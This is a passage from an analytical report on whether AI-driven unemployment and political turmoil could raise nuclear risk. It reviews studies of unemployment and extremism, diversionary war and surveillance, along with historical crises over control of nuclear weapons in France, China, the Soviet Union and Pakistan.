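Germany between the wars is the usual example of unemployment destroying a democracy, though the voting data show a more complicated connection. More than six million Germans were out of work in early 1932, and Adolf Hitler became chancellor a year later. According to *Climate of Hate*, a study of the German far right that reviews research on these elections, unemployed people tended to support extreme parties in 1932, but these included the Communists as well as the Nazis. The review also cites evidence that unemployment was linked to Nazi support in the elections of 1932 and 1933 but not in 1930, when the Nazis made their first great advance, from less than 3 per cent of the vote to 18.

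From 1930, the German government worsened the hardship of the slump by cutting public spending and raising taxes. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà et al., 2021) found that the Nazis did better in the districts where these measures hurt most.

De Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke (2013) looked beyond Germany in *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* and found that far-right parties gained most in countries whose economies had shrunk over several years. A single bad year mattered much less. The effect was strongest where democracy was new, where the far right already had seats in parliament, and where electoral rules made it easy for small parties to win seats. In the United States, elections continued as normal even though about a quarter of the workforce was unemployed in 1933.

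Unemployment helped to make the Nazis the largest party in Germany, but a few people at the top decided to hand them the government. The Nazi share of the vote fell from 37 to 33 per cent between July and November 1932, and President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor less than three months later because conservative politicians thought they could control him. No study of trade or robots includes a democratic breakdown like this, because the shocks studied were much smaller than the Depression and most of the countries had long-established democracies.

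### Compensation and blame

Governments can weaken the political effect of job losses by helping the people who suffer them. *Costly Jobs* (Margalit, 2011) found that American voters punished a sitting president for local jobs lost to foreign competition. The effect was smaller in areas where the government had approved more of the affected workers for retraining and income support. Workers in those areas may have differed in other ways, but the result agrees with the finding that the availability of other jobs nearby reduced rioting in 1830.

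Taking help away seems to have the opposite effect. Britain cut welfare payments after 2010, and Fetzer (*Did Austerity Cause Brexit?*, 2019) found that support for the anti-EU party UKIP rose more where the cuts were deeper. Colantone and Stanig blame the Brexit vote on job losses without effective compensation, but they infer this from voting patterns and did not compare regions that received more help with those that received less.

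Replacing the lost jobs may not be enough to prevent a political reaction. *Effect of Industrial Robots on Employment in China* cites research by Dauth and colleagues, who found that new service jobs in Germany offset the factory jobs lost to robots. But a former machinist who now works in a warehouse may earn less and resent it.

The political effect of anger over job losses depends on whom people blame. In the British survey, attitudes to immigration were more closely related to a region's import shock than to its number of immigrants. Colantone and Stanig think immigrants may have become scapegoats for economic decline. Their conclusion is slightly weaker in the 2018 version of *Global Competition and Brexit*, which found more support for leaving the EU in regions with more immigrants from countries that had recently joined.

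People can also blame a foreign state, which matters more for nuclear risk. Autor and colleagues cite two studies in which members of Congress from districts hit harder by Chinese imports were more likely to support foreign-policy bills critical of China. This is a rare case of job losses affecting how one nuclear-armed state treats another. But a critical bill is far less serious than a military confrontation, and voters could trace these losses to China more easily than AI job losses to a rival state. Margalit found that American voters reacted more strongly to jobs lost to foreign competition than to jobs lost for other reasons.

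Political organisations influence who gets blamed for job losses. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig says he suspects that the decline of trade unions helps explain why European workers turned to the right. Unions used to direct such grievances towards higher wages and welfare spending, and robots have contributed to the fall in membership. Autor and colleagues discuss a theory by Gennaioli and Tabellini that people may demand less redistribution when economic losses lead them to identify with a nation or culture instead of a class. Anger about lost jobs could then reduce support for the policies most likely to calm that anger.

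### Surveillance and protest in autocracies

People in a state without free elections cannot vote out a government they are angry with, so job losses might be more likely to cause unrest there. But AI could also help such a state prevent unrest. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of protests in China with government contracts for facial-recognition software in *AI-tocracy*, and found that local authorities bought more of this software after unrest in their area.

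The researchers used weather to test whether the purchases reduced protests, because people protest more in good weather and the weather has nothing to do with local politics. The same good weather produced fewer protests in areas that had bought more facial recognition. The companies that won these contracts also became more innovative and more likely to export, which could make the technology available to other governments.

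This evidence weakens the case that hardship from job losses would lead to mass unrest in China, and perhaps in Russia and North Korea. But the study covers local protests during years when the Chinese economy was growing, and cameras that deter a few hundred people might not deter a few hundred thousand. Street surveillance also does little to stop rivals inside the leadership from plotting a coup, and a government that suppresses every small protest may learn too late how unpopular it has become.

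### How far the results apply to AI

AI could displace workers faster than Chinese imports did, leaving them less time to retrain or move. But the interwar evidence suggests the length of a slump matters more than how suddenly it begins. A sharp wave of AI layoffs followed by rehiring might do less political damage than a decade in which graduates slowly gave up on finding good work.

AI would also affect different workers. Imports and robots mainly hurt manufacturing workers without degrees, while present-day AI mostly affects office work. Graduates are more likely to vote and may be better at organising, so their protests could be harder to ignore. There is little reason to assume they would support the same parties as former factory workers. They might just demand restrictions on AI. In a 2017 survey cited by Frey and colleagues, 58 per cent of Americans already thought there should be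 limits on how many jobs businesses can replace with machines, even when the machines are better and cheaper. An elected government could meet that demand without a breakdown of order.

Autor and colleagues think trade had such strong political effects because the losses fell on particular towns and groups, whereas new technology affects rich cities as well as factory towns. If five towns each lose 20 per cent of their jobs, shops close and everyone notices. If the same number of losses were spread over a hundred towns of the same size, each would lose only 1 per cent, and many people would not know anybody who had lost work. Frey and colleagues point out that most American jobs are in sectors that imports cannot affect, but that automation can affect many of them. AI might therefore affect far more people than trade did while causing less anger in each town, at least until the total losses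 became very large.

The strongest reason for optimism is that AI could make countries richer. Bocconi University's account of the European robot research points out that firms that succeed in adopting robots produce resources that could pay for redistribution and help regional economies restructure. But trade also made countries richer on the whole, and the people it harmed received little. In industrial Britain, wages took about sixty years to catch up with output. Growth also has to occur where the government can tax it. If an American company's AI replaces programmers in Bengaluru, most of the profit may go to the United States, and the Indian government will have to pay for the consequences.

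Extrapolation suggests large changes in voting but no collapse. If AI hit some British regions three times as hard as Chinese imports did, and the effect grew in proportion, the voting gap between lightly and heavily hit regions would rise from 4.5 to 13.5 percentage points. That could easily change a government. But the German case suggests the effect may not grow in proportion, because a deep and lasting slump can give extremists enough seats to make a country ungovernable. The interwar results suggest this danger is greatest in new or weak democracies. Among the nuclear-armed states that hold elections, Pakistan fits that description best, but most of its workers do jobs that present-day AI cannot take.

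## Studies of domestic unrest and foreign wars

Mass unemployment or years of distrust could destabilise a nuclear-armed state without making it more dangerous to other countries. To lead to war, the turmoil would also have to change how the government behaves abroad or how its rivals treat it. Political scientists have studied this link since the 1960s, mostly by testing whether leaders in trouble at home start foreign conflicts. Their statistical results disagree, and closer study of the best-known example has weakened the case that leaders do this.

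### Why a troubled leader might want a conflict

Before Russia went to war with Japan in 1904, its interior minister reportedly wanted "a short victorious war" to hold back revolution. Revolution broke out during the war, which Russia lost. Levy's *Domestic Politics and War* lists this among many cases in which historians think leaders fought wars to solve domestic problems.

The theory of diversionary war borrows from sociology. Georg Simmel argued that conflict with outsiders unites a group, though he thought a war could also break up a badly divided state. Lewis Coser added that the group must already have some cohesion, and that its members must see the enemy as a threat to all of them. Levy complains that researchers who cite Coser often ignore these conditions. The conditions matter for the slow information route because if AI-made propaganda had divided a country badly enough to destabilise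 it, a foreign war would be less likely to unite people, and a leader would have less to gain from starting one.

Political scientists call the surge of support for a leader during a foreign conflict the rally effect. It can be large, but it fades. President George H. W. Bush's approval rating reached 89 per cent after the Gulf War in 1991, but he lost the election the following year, when many voters were unhappy about the economy. Zhang (2024) points out in *Domestic Turmoil and Diversionary Hypothesis* that leaders can also use foreign affairs without fighting. They can turn public attention to foreign policy if voters trust them on it, or blame another country for hardship at home.

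A desperate leader may fight even when defeat is likely, which political scientists call gambling for resurrection. Suppose a leader has a 20 per cent chance of staying in power without a war and a 30 per cent chance of winning one. If victory would secure the leader's position and defeat would end it, fighting raises the leader's chance of staying in power from 20 to 30 per cent, although the country will probably lose. A leader with a 60 per cent chance of staying in power without a war would do better to keep the peace. In the bargaining model, the desperate leader's gain is a private benefit from fighting. It exists only if defeat would leave the leader little worse off than losing office without a war.

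A leader who wants to rally the public needs to confront a country the public already dislikes, but one who wants to look competent gains more from standing up to a powerful opponent.

### What the statistical tests found

The first statistical studies counted riots, strikes and similar events in many countries and checked whether the same countries had more foreign conflicts. Most found no relationship. Levy considers this weak evidence, because most of the studies covered only 1955 to 1960, an unusually peaceful period. Richard Rosecrance, however, compared periods of European history between 1740 and 1960 and found that wars tended to come when governments were unstable and elites felt insecure.

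Gelpi (1997), in *Democratic Diversions*, thought earlier researchers had overlooked the ways leaders can respond to unrest other than by using force abroad. He argued that an autocrat can suppress protesters, while a democratic leader has more reason to distract them. He examined whether the challenging state used force in 180 international crises between 1948 and 1982. Unrest made democracies more likely to use force. Autocracies tended to repress the unrest, which made them less likely to use force abroad.

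Every case in Gelpi's sample was already a crisis, so his results do not show that unrest makes leaders start one. They are more relevant to a leader already in a confrontation, like the prime minister in the invented border crisis deciding whether to order an air strike. They also suggest that AI surveillance could make autocracies less likely to use foreign conflict to distract from unrest at home, because it makes repression easier.

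Other researchers disagree about which governments are more likely to use foreign conflict to distract from domestic problems. Zhang cites two studies that found democracies less likely to do so than autocracies and one that found them more likely. Schwarz (2022), in *Explaining patterns in the onset of interstate war*, built a mathematical model in which democracies are more sensitive to diversionary pressure. But he designed the model to explain patterns that others had reported, so it is not independent evidence for them.

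Studies of American presidents come closest to testing whether lost jobs lead to the use of force. According to Zhang, several researchers found that states, especially major powers, used force more often when unemployment or inflation was high, and Bruce Russett found that the United States used force significantly more often during economic downturns. Clifton Morgan and Kenneth Bickers argued that presidents worry most about losing their own supporters, and found that the United States started more disputes when the president's support within his party fell. James Meernik and Peter Waterman analysed opportunities to use force and found almost no link between domestic conditions and the use of force.

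Even if unemployment were reliably linked to American uses of force, the link might not extend to conflicts with nuclear powers. Most American uses of force in these years were displays of strength or small operations against much weaker countries. A president willing to bomb a militia during a recession might not take the same risk with Russia or China.

In *Diversionary War* (2012), Oakes treats foreign conflict as one of several options governments have for dealing with unrest, alongside repression and economic reform. She expects poor states to be more likely to resort to war because they have less money to spend on reform. She concludes that war is an ineffective way to manage unrest and that smaller conflicts make unrest worse. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of the book notes that leaders have kept choosing diversion despite this record. The record therefore offers only limited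 protection, because leaders may still start a conflict if they believe it will reduce unrest.

Zhang proposes that leaders are most likely to turn to foreign conflict when unrest is moderate, because minor protests give them no need for one and a revolution requires the army at home. He studied territorial, maritime and river disputes between 1962 and 2001 and recorded whether a state threatened, displayed or used force against its rival over the disputed issue. States did so in 5.9 per cent of cases, with each case covering one state's behaviour towards one rival in one year. The probability rose by about half as the number of domestic disturbances went from none to 30 a year. It then fell steeply, and at 80 disturbances it was lower than at none.

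The type of unrest also mattered. Demonstrations, strikes and riots had no detectable effect on whether a state initiated a dispute, and neither did revolutions, assassinations and guerrilla war. Purges and government crises did have an effect, and a rise from none to seven in a year raised the probability of initiating a dispute by about 40 per cent. This fits poorly with the usual account of how job loss could lead to war, because unemployed workers would be most likely to cause demonstrations and riots. They could still contribute indirectly, by causing a coalition to collapse or by leading a leader's colleagues to plot against him.

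Zhang's results are fragile. The curve and the effect of elite unrest pass the usual 5 per cent threshold only because he used a one-tailed test, which counts only effects in the direction he predicted, instead of the more common two-tailed test. His territorial disputes are all in the Americas and western Europe, so they exclude Kashmir and Taiwan.

The table summarises the studies that report a period and a sample.

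| Study | Period | Sample | Trouble at home | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan and Bickers | 1953–1976 | US disputes | Falling support in the president's party | More disputes |
| Meernik and Waterman | 1953–1988 | US opportunities to use force | Domestic conditions | Almost no link |
| Gelpi | 1948–1982 | 180 international crises | Unrest | Democracies use more force, autocracies less |
| Zhang | 1962–2001 | 5,766 yearly observations of states in disputes | Eight kinds of turmoil | Most disputes at moderate levels |

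### Why the results conflict

A study can miss the effects of unrest if they cancel out. Suppose unrest raises a democracy's yearly chance of starting a dispute from 6 to 8 per cent and lowers an autocracy's from 6 to 4 per cent. A study of equal numbers of both would find no average effect, even though unrest changed the behaviour of every government in the sample. The same can happen if moderate unrest encourages conflict and severe unrest prevents it.

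Researchers also measure domestic trouble in very different ways, including inflation, unemployment, riots, a president's approval rating and the risk of a coup. A leader might respond differently to each. High inflation may not threaten a popular government, and a government can face a coup even when the economy is doing well. Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans measured the danger to leaders directly, by estimating their chance of losing office, and found that leaders became less likely to start an international conflict as that chance rose.

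Foreign war can also cause domestic unrest. War often forces a government to raise taxes and conscript soldiers, which people may resist, and it can leave fewer troops to control a rebellion. If a country has riots and a foreign war in the same year, the war may therefore have caused the riots. Levy adds that a neighbour may attack because it sees the turmoil as an opportunity. A simple count of conflicts does not distinguish that attack from one the troubled government started as a diversion.

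If a government can see that a rival's leader needs an enemy, it may also avoid giving offence until the danger passes. The leader might then want a diversion but never find an opportunity for one, and the data would show no diversion. *Domestic Political Problems and Strategic Engagement* (2012) argues that very strong states, and states with domestic problems of their own, will not avoid a troubled rival in this way. Its tests on conflicts between 1946 and 2000 fit the argument.

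Findings also conflict on which countries leaders target during unrest. Peace Science Digest's *The House Is On Fire, Should We Go To War?* summarises a study by Kyle Haynes (2017), which found that leaders facing unrest were more likely to start conflicts with stronger states and tended to avoid traditional enemies. This supports the idea that leaders want to prove their competence and counts against the idea that they want to rally public support. But Zhang cites research by Sara Mitchell and Brandon Prins, who found that turmoil makes a state more likely to start a dispute with an established rival and less likely to start one with any other state. India and Pakistan are traditional enemies, so the two findings have opposite implications for the pair of nuclear-armed states where a diversionary conflict might be most dangerous.

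Wars are too rare for researchers to settle these disagreements, and wars between nuclear-armed states are far rarer. Researchers get larger samples by also counting threats, naval displays and border clashes, but a leader who would order a naval display to please voters might never consider a war.

### Argentina, Cyprus and China's borders

Case studies can show what leaders knew and when they decided. In *The Limits of Diversion*, Fravel (2010) tested diversionary war theory on two cases it should easily explain, reasoning that if it failed there, it would probably do worse elsewhere. The cases were Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, which a military junta ordered during an economic crisis, and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974. He found surprisingly little support for the theory in either. Turkey had an obvious foreign reason to invade, since a coup backed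 by Greece's military rulers had overthrown the president of Cyprus days earlier.

Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands has long been the standard example of a diversionary war. The government violently broke up a large demonstration in Buenos Aires on 30 March, and its troops landed on the islands three days later. Schenoni, Braniff and Battaglino (2019) re-examined the case in *Was the Malvinas/Falklands a Diversionary War?*, using documents that Argentina declassified in 2012, including testimony that hundreds of officials gave under oath to a secret inquiry soon after the war.

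According to the documents, the junta decided to invade well before the protest. Senior naval officers testified that the leadership had agreed on the invasion in late December 1981, and the junta formally decided on 5 January. Schenoni and colleagues say that opposition to the regime did not grow until at least two months later. The planners had originally chosen 15 May but moved the date forward because of a confrontation on South Georgia, another disputed island.

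The junta also did little to prepare for a rally in public support. The head of intelligence, who would have run a propaganda campaign, learned of the plan on the night of the landing, and the economy minister found out the next morning. The military did not need to be unpopular to take such risks. In December 1978, when the economy was recovering and Argentina had just won the football World Cup, it launched an operation to seize islands claimed by Chile and called it off only because of a storm.

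The officers' testimony calls for some caution, because after losing a war they had reason to describe it as patriotic rather than selfish. The written orders from January are stronger evidence. A defender of the theory could still reply that the economy was already weak and that the junta might have wanted to prevent unrest it expected. In *The Origins of the South Atlantic War*, Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen (2001) doubt that the junta needed to do this, because it had already left civil society too demobilised to threaten it.

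Schenoni and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that General Leopoldo Galtieri accepted the navy's invasion plan in return for its support for his presidency. If so, the war was meant to satisfy a few admirals rather than the public. A weak leader of a nuclear-armed state might similarly adopt a more aggressive policy to win the support of hardliners, even without mass protests. This would fit Zhang's finding that elite unrest matters more than mass protest.

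China's record suggests that turmoil can make a government more accommodating. Fravel found that China had settled 17 of its 23 territorial disputes between 1949 and 2005, usually accepting less than half of the contested land. Many of the compromises came when the regime felt insecure, including after the revolt in Tibet, the failure of the Great Leap Forward economic campaign, and the Tiananmen protests of 1989. China gave up land in exchange for help, such as a neighbour's promise not to support separatists. Fravel calls this "diversionary peace". He concludes in *Strong Borders, Secure Nation* (2008) that China has been less likely to use force over territory than many analysts expected.

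The logic applies best when a neighbour can help with the problem. A government facing an ethnic revolt near its border may badly need help from the country on the other side, while unemployed graduates in Shanghai would gain little from a border treaty unless it brought more trade. China's unsettled disputes include those over Taiwan and its long border with India, which are also the most likely to involve it in a confrontation with another nuclear-armed state.

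The diversion argument also depends on discontented citizens wanting, or at least welcoming, a tougher foreign policy. In *Domestic Kindling, International Sparks?*, Alkon and Logan (2025) tested this with a survey experiment in China that used multimedia material about two sources of discontent, the coronavirus and an economic slowdown. The material had strong direct effects, but they found no sign that worse conditions at home made people want a more aggressive foreign policy. The result held across hundreds of ways of analysing the data and in many subgroups.

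This finding weakens the claim that unemployment in China would create public demand for a confrontation. But watching a few minutes of video is a poor substitute for years without work, and people in an autocracy may not answer political questions freely. Leaders could also start a conflict because they wrongly expect the public to welcome it.

### Hardliners, revolutions and rivals

A country can become more aggressive because new people take power, even if they are not trying to distract the public from problems at home. Levy notes that the economic and social forces that brought Hitler to power were important causes of the Second World War, because he had expansionist aims of his own. AI could contribute to a similar change if job losses helped a belligerent party win an election. This could happen without riots or institutional breakdown, so it might not show up in studies of unrest.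 But people who vote for a nationalist party do not necessarily want war, and some radical-right parties in Europe are wary of military commitments abroad.

Voters can also push a reluctant leader into war. Levy cites the historian Ernest May, who concluded that domestic politics drove President William McKinley into the Spanish-American War of 1898 against his wishes. Public opinion has restrained leaders in other cases, and Levy found no good theory of when it has each effect.

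Some political scientists think the risk of war is particularly high when an autocracy becomes partly democratic. Many more people can then take part in politics, but courts, parties and parliaments are still weak, and politicians compete for support with nationalist appeals. Fravel thinks his two cases cast doubt on this argument as well. The argument would matter most for nuclear risk if the government of Russia, China or North Korea fell. Pakistan has recently moved away from democracy, towards rule by its army.

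Revolutions can cause wars by prompting other states to attack. Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, the year after the Iranian revolution, and Iran's new regime used the war to strengthen its hold on power. Levy sees a similar pattern in France in 1792 and Russia in 1918. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that attacks on a weakened country have been more common than diversionary wars, though Levy considers the question unresolved. China is again a partial exception. Fravel found that its radical politics rarely made it belligerent over territory, and that its 1958 shelling of islands held by Taiwan was perhaps the only clear case.

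In *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry*, Myrick and Wang tested whether rivals take advantage of political division in the United States. In an experiment with 2,046 Chinese adults, half read passages adapted from Chinese media about extreme division in American politics. They did not favour a more assertive Chinese foreign policy than the other half did, and they did not think the United States was any weaker.

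Myrick and Wang studied how eight rival governments reacted to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, when supporters of President Trump tried to stop Congress from confirming his election defeat. Four of the eight (China, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia) have nuclear weapons. Myrick and Wang used daily records of political events to compare the change in each rival's behaviour towards the United States with the change in its behaviour towards other countries. Hostility towards the United States rose slightly, mostly through statements mocking American democracy, and the increase disappeared within two weeks.

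This is reassuring and unusually direct evidence about how nuclear-armed rivals behave during a contested transfer of power. But the Capitol attack lasted hours, and the United States kept control of its armed forces throughout. A rival might behave differently if two people claimed the presidency for months, or if a weaker country's army split. Myrick and Wang also point out that rivals might be cautious because they fear that a divided America will look for a scapegoat. In that case, the belief that leaders start conflicts abroad to distract from trouble at home would help to keep the peace.

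A government troubled at home may lose interest in the rest of the world, which can tempt an aggressor if other countries depend on that government's protection. Levy reports a common argument that Britain could have deterred Germany in 1914 with a clear promise to defend France, and that British public opinion prevented its leaders from making one. An American government absorbed in a crisis over jobs could create similar doubt about its promises to allies in Europe or Asia, without intending any conflict.

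### When both sides have nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons make gambling for resurrection much less attractive. A leader who is about to lose office may have little more to lose from an ordinary defeat, but nuclear retaliation could kill that leader and destroy the country. As in the bargaining model, however, fear of retaliation does little to prevent an air strike or the seizure of an island if the leader expects the fighting to stay limited.

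The Falklands War shows that a nuclear arsenal does not prevent such attacks. Britain had nuclear weapons in 1982 and Argentina did not. According to Schenoni and colleagues, Argentine planners expected a substantial British military response and went ahead anyway. But they were gambling on a conventional war over remote islands, and Britain's survival was not at stake. If both sides have nuclear weapons, each has more reason to fear that a small war might escalate.

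Statistical findings on conflict between pairs of nuclear-armed states are mixed. Robert Rauchhaus (2009) found that such pairs were much less likely than others to fight wars but more likely to have smaller clashes, a pattern that would suit a leader who wanted a limited confrontation. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller (2015) re-examined the question and found no significant difference in the likelihood of wars or smaller clashes. So few of these pairs have existed, and they have fought so few wars, that a small change in method can reverse the result.

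Zhang's figures allow a rough estimate of the risk, though his sample includes none of the main nuclear rivalries. A 40 per cent rise from the average of 5.9 per cent would give a troubled state about an 8.3 per cent chance of starting a dispute with a given rival in a year. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 50 of these disputes became a war. The chance of war would then rise from about 1.2 to 1.7 per cent over a decade of continuous elite turmoil. The invented chain of probabilities put the chance of war after instability at 10 per cent, which is probably too high unless nuclear rivals are much more prone to war than the states Zhang studied.

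The estimate could be too low if both rivals were in turmoil at once. In most cases, a calm government can protect itself from a troubled neighbour by avoiding a quarrel. *Domestic Political Problems and Strategic Engagement* suggests that this restraint disappears when the potential target is very strong or has problems of its own. A nuclear-armed rival could meet the first condition, and could also meet the second if AI caused hardship in both countries. Both leaders might then have something to gain from a confrontation, and neither would have much reason to avoid one.

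## Historical cases of political turmoil in nuclear-armed states

Political turmoil can make a nuclear-armed state dangerous because it may loosen leaders' control of the weapons, even if they don't seek a foreign conflict to distract the public. Rebels might seize a warhead, officers might receive orders from two governments, or a rival might mistake a precautionary alert for preparations to attack. In *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises*, Sokolski and Tertrais (2013) collected studies of four states where control came into question: France, China, the Soviet Union and Pakistan. They count nine states that have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which gave up its weapons, but excluding Israel. By that count, nearly half have had such a crisis.

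### France and the bomb at Reggan

On the night of 21 April 1961, four French generals began a coup in Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. At Reggan, in the Algerian Sahara, a French team was preparing a nuclear test, which it had postponed to 1 May because the device needed more work. After the coup began, de Gaulle ordered an earlier date. General Maurice Challe, one of the plotters, telephoned the test commander, General Jean Thiry. According to the physicist Yves Rocard, Challe asked Thiry to keep the bomb "for us".

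Thiry hesitated for about a day. The military commander for the Sahara had joined the rebels, and some soldiers at the base sympathised with them. By one account, an engineer drove the nuclear part of the device to the test tower in a small Citroën while an empty, guarded convoy served as a decoy. The team detonated the device at dawn on 25 April, despite sand winds. The rebel leaders had given up about four hours earlier. The yield was around one kiloton, although the designers had expected between 6 and 18. The test was the weakest of France's atmospheric tests in Algeria, and Jadaliyya notes that people often call it a failure.

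Historians disagree about why France hurried. Donald Brennan wrote in 1968 that it wanted to keep the bomb from the rebels. The terrorism expert Brian Jenkins repeated this story, but in 2008 he said it never happened. RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013) describes his later book on the question. Tertrais, who wrote the collection's chapter on France, concludes that de Gaulle mainly wanted to show who was in charge, and three people who had worked with de Gaulle said much the same. Fear that the rebels would capture the bomb seems to have mattered more to Thiry.

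Tertrais doubts that the rebels could have used the device as a weapon. The team stored the device's nuclear core and explosives in separate buildings, and the machinery to assemble them was in the test tower, about 50 kilometres away. But the rebels could have announced that they had a bomb, and staff at the base feared such blackmail. De Gaulle's order created another danger because, with his authority under threat, he brought forward a nuclear explosion before the device was ready, partly for political effect.

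### China's Red Guards

Mao Zedong launched China's Cultural Revolution in 1966 and encouraged young radicals, called Red Guards, to attack officials he considered disloyal. Mark Stokes describes in Sokolski and Tertrais's collection how the conflict spread to the nuclear programme. Engineers at a weapons factory in Qinghai province split into rival factions. In January 1967 a group led by Mao's nephew tried to occupy nuclear facilities, and Nie Rongzhen, the head of the weapons programme, ordered forces to stop them. The military commander in Xinjiang threatened to take over the nuclear test site unless Mao restrained the Red Guards. After soldiers killed 169 civilians while retaking a newspaper office in Qinghai's capital, Premier Zhou Enlai imposed martial law on the province, and the army took control of the weapons factory.

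In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead over populated parts of its own territory. Mao and Zhou probably authorised the test, although Stokes suggests that revolutionary enthusiasm inspired the missile force to carry it out and that some people saw it as unauthorised. Kulacki (2015) replies in *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles* that Zhou chaired the meeting that approved the test in March 1966, before the Cultural Revolution began, and that the memoir Stokes cites describes a careful process in which Mao and Zhou authorised it.

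According to Kulacki, the leaders worried that Red Guards would delay the test. Red Guards were commandeering trains all over China and might have taken the one carrying the warheads. His version fits the published Chinese histories, though he acknowledges that the archives behind them are closed. Even in his version, Red Guards who only wanted a train could have ended up with nuclear weapons.

In October 1969 China's defence minister, Lin Biao, put the army on higher alert, apparently without asking Mao, who was furious. Stokes says the move looked tantamount to a coup. China and the Soviet Union had fought on their border earlier that year, so Soviet commanders could have mistaken a move in a Chinese power struggle for preparation for war.

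China later stored most of its warheads far inland, in a complex near Taibai Mountain, and put them under a unit separate from the missile brigades. Stokes thinks the turmoil encouraged this arrangement, though fear of a Soviet attack could also explain the remote mountain site.

### The Soviet coup and collapse

The people who took over the Soviet nuclear command system in August 1991 already held senior posts in the state. They included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service. The plotters wanted to stop President Mikhail Gorbachev from signing a treaty that would have loosened the union. On 18 August they cut off all communications at his holiday home in Crimea. The next day officers flew his *Cheget*, the briefcase from which he could authorise a nuclear launch, to Moscow. He regained control about 73 hours after losing it.

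The defence minister and the chief of the general staff had nuclear briefcases too. Nikolai Sokov explains in Sokolski and Tertrais's collection that when the president was out of contact, the holders of these briefcases gained the ability to raise the alert level and, if the warning system registered an attack, to order a launch. This arrangement kept deterrence working if an enemy killed the president, but it also helped anyone who could cut his telephone lines. Sokov could not establish whether the plotters could have ordered a launch without a warning of attack, because much about the system remains secret.

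Sokov reports that the plotters put nuclear forces on high alert for several hours on 19 August, and suggests they may have wanted to warn the West not to interfere. His evidence for what happened at the bases is thin. A submarine commander recalled 20 years later that missile submarines in port had been ready to fire, and a former navigator's story on a blog describes crews loading nuclear weapons onto aircraft near Khabarovsk.

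Tertrais gives a more comforting account in his introduction to the same book. He writes that the chiefs of the three strategic services cut the plotters off from the nuclear network, and that one of them visibly lowered the readiness of mobile missiles to reassure Washington. Sokov thinks orders from above bypassed these commanders. A third writer believes the missiles returned to their garrisons so that officers could monitor the crews. American analysts watching the missiles move would have had to guess who gave the order and why.

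The break-up of the Soviet Union also threatened control of its nuclear weapons. During violence in Azerbaijan in January 1990, nationalists reportedly tried to seize nuclear weapons near Baku. An anonymous participant said that a crowd blocked a runway as bombers prepared to fly the weapons out, and that one crew fired its cannon into the concrete to scare people away. A second source confirmed the broad outline of this account. The army then removed nuclear weapons from most of the smaller republics, so only four of the fifteen new states had any when the union dissolved in December 1991.

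Ukraine was the hardest of these cases. Short-range nuclear weapons had left the country by May 1992, but long-range ones remained, and different people each controlled only part of what was needed to use them.

| Needed to use a long-range weapon in Ukraine | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Missiles and bombers | Ukraine, after their officers swore allegiance to it in early 1992 |
| Warheads | Ukraine, at two air bases from May 1992 and elsewhere by 1993 |
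| Codes to arm the warheads | Moscow |
| Targeting data | Moscow, which had reportedly removed the data from cruise-missile warheads |

Ukraine had promised to give up nuclear weapons, but its new military staff still studied whether it could use them to deter Russia. The staff advised against trying, partly because the missiles could not hit a target as close as Moscow and partly because maintaining an arsenal would have required a new industry. Sokov also attributes much of Ukraine's disarmament to American pressure and financial help. He doubts that the United States could manage another nuclear state's collapse in the same way, because other powers would now compete for influence.

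Economic hardship also created a risk of nuclear theft. Russian inflation reached an estimated 2,200 per cent in 1992 and left nuclear workers with almost worthless salaries. Leonid Smirnov, who worked at a fuel plant in Podolsk, stole weapons-grade uranium in amounts of 50 to 70 grams, small enough to pass as normal production losses, and kept it in a jar on his balcony. He had 1.5 kilograms, far too little for a bomb, when police found it by chance after arresting three friends he had met at a railway station.

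Of these cases, Smirnov's most resembles the route from job loss to nuclear conflict, but the resemblance is limited. He stole because his wages had lost their value, but he still had a job, and the danger was theft rather than war. Job losses from AI would create a similar danger only if they damaged public finances so badly that a government could no longer pay the people who handle its nuclear material.

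### Pakistan's changes of power

Pakistan's governments have changed by coup, dismissal and sudden death, but its nuclear programme has continued with little disruption. In Sokolski and Tertrais's collection, Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who once worked for the body that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, attributes this continuity to a national consensus in favour of the bomb. When General Zia-ul-Haq overthrew Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto in 1977, for instance, he kept the most important officials on the committee that coordinated the programme.

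Pakistan faced a harder test in August 1988, when a plane crash killed Zia and several other senior commanders. By then the country could have assembled a few nuclear devices at short notice. General Mirza Aslam Beg, who took over the army, could have declared martial law, but he let the chairman of the Senate, Ghulam Ishaq Khan, become president, as the constitution required. Ishaq Khan had been involved in the nuclear programme since the 1970s, so someone who understood it was still in charge.

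Pakistan's elected leaders had limited control over its nuclear weapons. Benazir Bhutto, who became prime minister after the November 1988 election, said the president and the army never kept her fully informed about the weapons, but Mirza Aslam Beg, then the army chief, says scientists briefed her in detail. President Ghulam Ishaq Khan kept the programme's secret files and handed them to the military when he had to leave office in 1993. The army seized power again in October 1999, about a year and a half after Pakistan's nuclear tests and four months before the country formally announced a National Command Authority.

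Continuity in Pakistan's nuclear programme came mainly from the army and could end if the army split. That continuity did not keep the programme's secrets safe. In the 1990s, a smuggling network run by the scientist A. Q. Khan copied three warhead designs, at least one of which reached Libya.

### Washington in 2021 and the Wagner mutiny

The crowd that attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 had gathered after weeks of false claims that Donald Trump had won the election. Two days later General Mark Milley, the president's senior military adviser, phoned his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to assure him that the United States was stable and would not attack. He had made a similar call on 30 October 2020. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa revealed the calls in *Peril* (2021). Milley told the Senate that intelligence had convinced him China feared an attack, and that he was certain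 Trump did not intend one. He said he had coordinated both calls with the defence secretary's office, but Christopher Miller, the acting secretary in January, denied authorising the second.

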